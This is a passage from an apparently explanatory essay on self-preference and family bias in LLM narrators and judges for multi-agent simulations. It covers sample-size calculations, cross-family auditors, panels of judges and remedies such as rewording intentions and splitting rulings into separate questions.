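The five-point effect here is a difference in differences, so it could come from one narrator that adds five points for players that share its base model or from two narrators that each add 2.5. If both add five, roughly the bias Awuni and colleagues found in judges, the effect is ten points and about 800 rulings per cell are enough.

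Because rulings within a run are correlated, the required number of rulings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of rulings per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The table shows the required number for a five-point effect and 20 rulings per run.

| Correlation between rulings in a run | Rulings per cell | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 6,100 | 310 |
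| 0.25 | 18,000 | 900 |

Longer runs are a poor substitute for more runs. If rulings within a run have a correlation of 0.25, the researcher needs nearly 800 runs per cell, however many rulings each run contains. Because of this correlation, confidence intervals should also come from resampling whole runs, not single rulings. Lin did the equivalent by resampling whole exam questions.

Measuring the effect from final outcomes alone usually takes more runs than measuring it from individual rulings. Suppose Maeve wins a run if at least five of nine rulings go her way, and one narrator is five percentage points more likely to rule for players that share its base model. If the rulings are independent, final outcomes require about 530 runs per cell and individual rulings about 350. If rulings in the same run have a correlation of 0.25, final outcomes require about 1,400 and individual rulings about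 1,050.

Replay needs fewer rulings because the narrators rule on the same actions, so differences in the actions' difficulty cancel. If the two narrators' rulings have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,600 recorded actions from each player family are enough. Scenes in which players succeed about half the time are also much more informative than scenes in which they usually succeed. When nine attempts in ten succeed, a bias that would add five points to a 50% chance of success adds so little that detecting it takes roughly 10,000 rulings per cell.

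A researcher who tries several scales, wordings and outcomes will probably find a family effect in one of them by chance. Awuni and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their prompts before the analysis, with 134 for exploration and 66 for confirmation. After they removed a few faulty prompts, the confirmation set gave a lift of 6.2 points, close to the 6.7 for all the prompts. A narrator test could hold back a third of its scenes in the same way, if those scenes alone supply enough rulings.

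## Whether a narrator from another family removes the effect

A designer who suspects that a narrator favours players from its own model family can use a narrator from another family. If Maeve runs on a Qwen model and a Llama model rules on her attempts, she loses any extra support a Qwen narrator gives Qwen players. But the Llama narrator also differs in how lenient it is and in what it assumes about markets and strikes.

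The notation of the crossed design separates these changes. When a player from family $f$ moves from a narrator in its own family to one in family $g$, its success rate falls by

$$S(f,f) - S(g,f) = (a_f - a_g) + (\gamma_{ff} - \gamma_{gf})$$

The first bracket is the difference in leniency, and the second is the family effect. In the invented grid of three narrators and three players, player A succeeds 69% of the time under narrator A and 53% under narrator B. Ten of those 16 points come from leniency and six from the family effect. A researcher who treated the whole drop as bias would put the bias at more than two and a half times its actual size. If narrator B had been more lenient than narrator A, the success rate might not have dropped at all.

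Differences between models can easily be larger than the family effect. The judges' bias toward relatives was about five points, but in Jain and Sandhu's tests the same agent's reward varied by 15 points depending on which model played the customer.

A narrator from another family also makes many of the same mistakes, because, as Kim and colleagues found, models from different developers often choose the same wrong answers. Where its mistakes differ, some sound plans will fail. In the earlier hypothetical example, one plan in five rests on a false premise, and unsound plans succeed in 12% of turns with a same-family narrator and 7% with a cross-family one. Suppose the premises are yes-or-no claims and each narrator is wrong about one in five. The same-family narrator then wrongly blocks sound plans in 8% of turns and the cross-family narrator in 13%. Both therefore rule wrongly in 20% of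 turns, and only a more accurate narrator would reduce that total.

Changing the narrator also does not change how outcomes are scored. In a set-up like that of Smith and colleagues, where a reward model scores them, a designer would have to check that model's family too.

### When players come from several families

If Maeve runs on a Gemma model and Linnea on a Llama model, a narrator from either family is related to one of them. Awuni and colleagues' tests of judges suggest how much this could matter. If each judge favours its own relatives and is otherwise neutral, the four measured lifts imply that the Gemma judge adds about 6.9 points to a Gemma response's chance of winning, and the Llama judge adds about 1.3 points to a Llama response's. A narrator from a fifth family would avoid both biases, but a comparison of all the leading models may already use every family.

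Using a narrator from every family makes the biases partly cancel, but they would cancel completely only if they were equally strong. Averaged over the four judges, Gemma's advantage over Llama would be $(6.9 - 1.3)/4 = 1.4$ points. Maeve would then have about a 53% chance of winning most of nine independent rulings, compared with 67% under a Gemma narrator alone.

In the panel comparison by Awuni and colleagues, one judge related to a candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes. Leaving one family out of the balanced reference panel, a milder change, altered between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. The reference panel's verdicts aren't necessarily correct, so these figures measure how much results depend on who judges, not how often a panel is wrong.

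The researchers advise against letting one candidate's family dominate the panel, and recommend reporting how the results change with the panel's composition. A simulation that mixes model families could similarly report each player's success rate under each narrator.

### When the lineage is unclear

Model names don't always show which models are related, as the nearly identical mistakes of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 suggest. Some models are also trained on another family's output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text from its own R1 model, so it could count as a member of either family.

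*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists it under DeepSeek and also measures how differently nine models behave. Each model answered the same five probe prompts, and the researchers turned its answers into a vector of numbers that summarises its behaviour. The distance between two models is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is close to zero for models that behave alike. The distances between Qwen and GPT models were 0.045 to 0.065, about the same as between two models from one family. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at least 0.103 from every other model.

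The measure is based on only five prompts. But if it is roughly right, replacing a Qwen narrator with a GPT one may change less than you would expect from the names. Choosing the most distant model is not a safe solution either, as the same researchers' main experiment shows.

### A second model that reviews the first

In that experiment, one model answered multiple-choice questions from four subjects in MMLU-Pro, and a second model, the auditor, read its reasoning and gave the final answers. The researchers added a misleading cue to each prompt. For example, an authority cue said that leading experts recommended a certain option, and a bandwagon cue said that most respondents had chosen it. A distraction cue added an irrelevant remark, and a sycophancy cue stated the user's own opinion. The prompt did not warn the auditor about bias.

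The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each cue. Each figure covers 200 questions, and the last column averages the other four.

| Models, in order | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, then Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, then GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
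| Qwen 2.5 72B, then GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, then MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, then DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, then Kimi K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that same-family auditing is not enough. Under the authority cue, the same-family Qwen pair raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%, while GPT-4o as auditor raised it to 82.8%. GPT-4o also did better than the Qwen pair on the bandwagon and distraction cues. But GPT-4o was the best of five outside auditors, and the Qwen pair had a higher average than the other four. On the bandwagon and authority cues, most of the outside auditors made the answers worse than with no audit.

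The comparison also changes both the reviewer's family and the model that answers first. In the same-family pair, the small Qwen model answered first and the large one reviewed it, while in the other pairs the large Qwen model answered first. A fairer test would have another Qwen model review the large one's answers. The researchers give no confidence intervals. With 200 questions, the standard error of the gap between 66.5% and 74.0% is about 4.6 points if the two sets of answers are independent.

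Outside auditors did better on questions of preference, which asked for the response people had preferred when a user's stated opinion pointed the other way. The large Qwen model alone was right 25.5% of the time, the Qwen pair 40.5%, and the five outside auditors between 45.0% and 53.0%. Many rulings in a social simulation resemble these questions more than exam questions. But GPT-4o alone scored 58.5%, so the designer would have done better to replace the Qwen model than to have GPT-4o review it.

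Kimi was right 87.5% of the time when it answered alone under the bandwagon cue, more often than any other model, but its accuracy fell to 40.0% when it reviewed the Qwen model's reasoning. A narrator also reads someone else's reasoning, because players often explain why their plans should work. A model's knowledge and independence when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how well it rules.

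The researchers then built a rule for choosing an auditor for each cue. The rule scored each candidate on its distance from the first model, its accuracy when answering alone and its measured success as an auditor on a calibration set. On separate test questions, accuracy was 88.4% with the rule, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed everything and 80.5% with no audit. Nearly all of the gain came from sending the sycophancy questions to GLM-5. When the score left out measured success as an auditor, the rule picked Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 66.0%. For a simulation, this suggests testing candidate narrators on attempts with known correct outcomes before considering how distant they are from the players.

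### What a panel adds

A panel of narrators from several families might solve the problem more thoroughly than a single narrator from another family. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a panel for judges, when most automatic evaluations relied on GPT-4 alone. It used three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which scored each answer separately. Their scores were combined by majority vote for right-or-wrong questions and by averaging for ratings.

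On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did. On Natural Questions, for example, agreement was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4. On one set of multi-step questions, each model's score was most inflated when it judged itself, which is why the researchers thought mixing families would help.

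Much of the gap on Natural Questions came from the prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement to 0.725, and Haiku alone had already reached 0.749. The difference between the panel's scores and human scores did vary less than any single judge's. But the panel included models from the same families as several it was scoring, so it diluted those judges' preferences without removing them.

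Later work measured how much independent information such panels contain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language-inference collections. In two of them, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. On the first collection, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for correlated answers given earlier, nine judges are then worth

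$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two collections, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although nobody could have identified that judge without the human labels.

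Family explained little of the correlation between judges' errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Family mattered more on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the correlation was 0.11 higher for related judges than for unrelated ones.

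Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd, since many items are ambiguous. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Narrators from different families favor different players, so a mixed panel reduces family preference, but a vote can't remove a mistake that the families share. In the hypothetical example, each cross-family narrator shares the player's mistake 35% of the time. If three such narrators voted independently, a majority would share it 28% of the time. Under a standard model of correlated votes, with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the figure is about 33%. Using three narrators instead of one would therefore reduce successful unsound plans only from 7.0 to 6.6 per 100 turns.

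Adding more narrators would barely help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges on similar tasks still held only about two votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the whole spread of human answers, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. If $J$ is the squared error to expect from asking one person at random and $\mathcal{E}$ is the panel's squared error, the panel is worth

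$$\nu_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{J}{\mathcal{E}}$$

people. On the three collections, this came to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised it only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

This measure suits simulations well because a narrator often has to decide whether a character does something that people would do only some of the time. For the same reason, a majority vote can be the wrong way to combine narrators. If 60% of real buyers would accept Maeve's offer, and five independent narrators each accept it with a probability of 60%, the majority accepts 68% of the time. Following one randomly chosen vote keeps the rate at 60%.

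The researchers also found that choosing the most accurate judges produces a redundant panel. With panels of five or seven, replacing at most two members increased the diversity of the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. To apply this to narrators, a designer would need a set of rulings that people had already made, because finding the redundant models requires knowing their errors.

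A panel of narrators also has a practical difficulty that a panel of judges doesn't. The panel can vote on whether Maeve's attempt succeeds, but a single model from one family must then write the description of the event that enters Linnea's memory.

### Changing what the narrator reads and decides

One remedy keeps the narrator but has a separate model rewrite every player's intention in the same plain style before the narrator reads it, so that no player benefits from writing like the narrator. This is the most direct test of whether the narrator favors writing that is familiar to it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training both affect self-preference and can help reduce it.

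Rewording could also remove the weak arguments that made models more lenient in the Call of Cthulhu study, whatever model the narrator ran on. But it would not change the plan, so a narrator that treated vinegar as a cure for bruises would still let the vinegar trick work. It would also damage scenes where the outcome depends on how a character speaks. If a rewriter reduces Maeve's sales pitch to "Maeve asks for a higher price", her skill as a saleswoman no longer affects the outcome.

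Another approach is to divide a ruling into smaller decisions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges choose the better of two responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice. The idea is that a familiar style will have less influence on a narrow question than on an overall impression.

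To measure the bias, the researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find pairs of responses of about equal quality. They counted how often a judge chose its own response in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose another model's response in both orders when neither response was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no significant difference. Gemma 3 27B favoured its own by 15.2 points, while Llama 3.3 70B was 15.1 points against its own. This resembles the earlier pattern of strong family preference in Gemma judges and little or none in Llama judges, although it measures preference for a model's own responses, not its family's. A narrator could even be harsher on players from its own family, in which case replacing it would raise their success rate.

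Asking separate questions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the four models the researchers tested, all of which strongly favoured their own responses. Most of the reduction came from one model, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Bias in the other three must therefore have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Just asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased the bias. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate self-preference from family preference, and that the method costs more to run.

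A narrator could use the same method by deciding separately whether Maeve has what she needs, whether her claim about the apples is true, and whether Linnea has a reason to refuse. A charming pitch might then have less influence on the factual questions, but the narrator would still answer them based on its own beliefs.

Program code can make some decisions instead of the narrator, as it does with coins in Concordia and with dice in Berlaimont and colleagues' game. However, a language model may still have to translate players' free text for the code, and a narrator can favour a player when it sets the odds for a die roll. Designers can avoid both problems by giving players a fixed list of actions, but this removes the freedom that made a language-model narrator attractive.

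### The remedies side by side

The entries below combine the measurements on judges with inferences about narrators. The costs are relative to a single narrator from the players' family.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outside narrator | Extra support for relatives, if its lineage is truly separate | Mistakes common to many families, and its own leniency and tastes | A second model to run, and a loss of control over narrator ability | Judges, plus single rulings in the Call of Cthulhu study, which found no systematic family effect |
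| Narrators that rotate between runs | Much of the advantage of any one family, on average | A biased narrator in individual runs, unequal biases and shared mistakes | Several models to run and more runs to average over | Awuni and colleagues' balanced panel of judges |
| A panel that votes on each ruling | Much of the family preference and some individual mistakes | Shared mistakes, and the bias of whichever model writes the event | One ruling call for each member of the panel | Judges, in work by Verga and colleagues and by Kohli |
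| A second model that reviews rulings | Some mistakes, if the reviewer suits the task | Mistakes that the reviewer accepts, and new ones that it adds | About twice the response time | Judges, in work by Wang and colleagues |
| Rewording intentions | Familiar style and padded arguments | Shared beliefs, and the rewriter's own slant | One short call for each action | Judges, plus the effect of wording on rulings in the Call of Cthulhu study |
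| Separate questions | Part of the preference for a familiar style | Shared beliefs | Longer or additional calls | Four judges that favoured their own text |
| Code for countable outcomes | Any bias in the outcomes that code decides | Bias in translating free text and in everything code does not decide | Programming time and less freedom for players | Already in use with narrators, though its effect on family preference is an inference |

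Narrators can also rotate within a run, with a different one each turn. This stops one narrator's bias from building up over a whole strike, but each new narrator has to continue a story it did not start. The record may show that the guard fell asleep but not that the previous narrator had been treating him as lazy. Rotating between runs keeps each story consistent and lets a researcher compare results by narrator.

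The remedies also work on different parts of the problem, so a designer can combine them. In Fruitville, code could handle the coins, a rewriter could standardise statements about physical actions, and a narrator that changes between runs could handle everything else. None of this would correct an error about strikes that every available model shares. For that, the designer would need evidence about real strikes, such as a table of how often and how quickly employers gave in, which the narrator or the code could use to set the odds.

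### Reasons to keep one model

When one model fills every role, the narrator and the players have the same ability. Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones, so if an experiment changes both the narrator's family and its ability, the researcher can't tell which one changed the result.

A laboratory that runs an open model on its own machines needs more memory or more time to run a second model as narrator. A team that pays for each word through a commercial service may find an outside narrator cheaper, as Verga and colleagues did with their panel of small models. A panel also has to run only when the narrator makes a ruling, which accounts for a fraction of the calls in each turn.

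Using one model also makes studies easier to repeat and compare. The Concordia Contest organisers used one model partly to make comparison easier. An outside narrator from a commercial service could change during a study, and Yang and colleagues recommend checking judges for bias periodically because new versions can behave differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of a freely downloadable model.

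These advantages are greatest when all the players run on one model and the researcher compares versions of a scene. They are much smaller when the players come from different families or when the researcher measures a rate, such as how often strikes succeed. In those cases, a researcher could use the single narrator for most runs and repeat a sample of them with narrators from at least two other families.

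That sample also needs some players from other families. If some runs use Llama players, for example, the researcher can see whether a Qwen narrator is as generous to them as to Qwen players.
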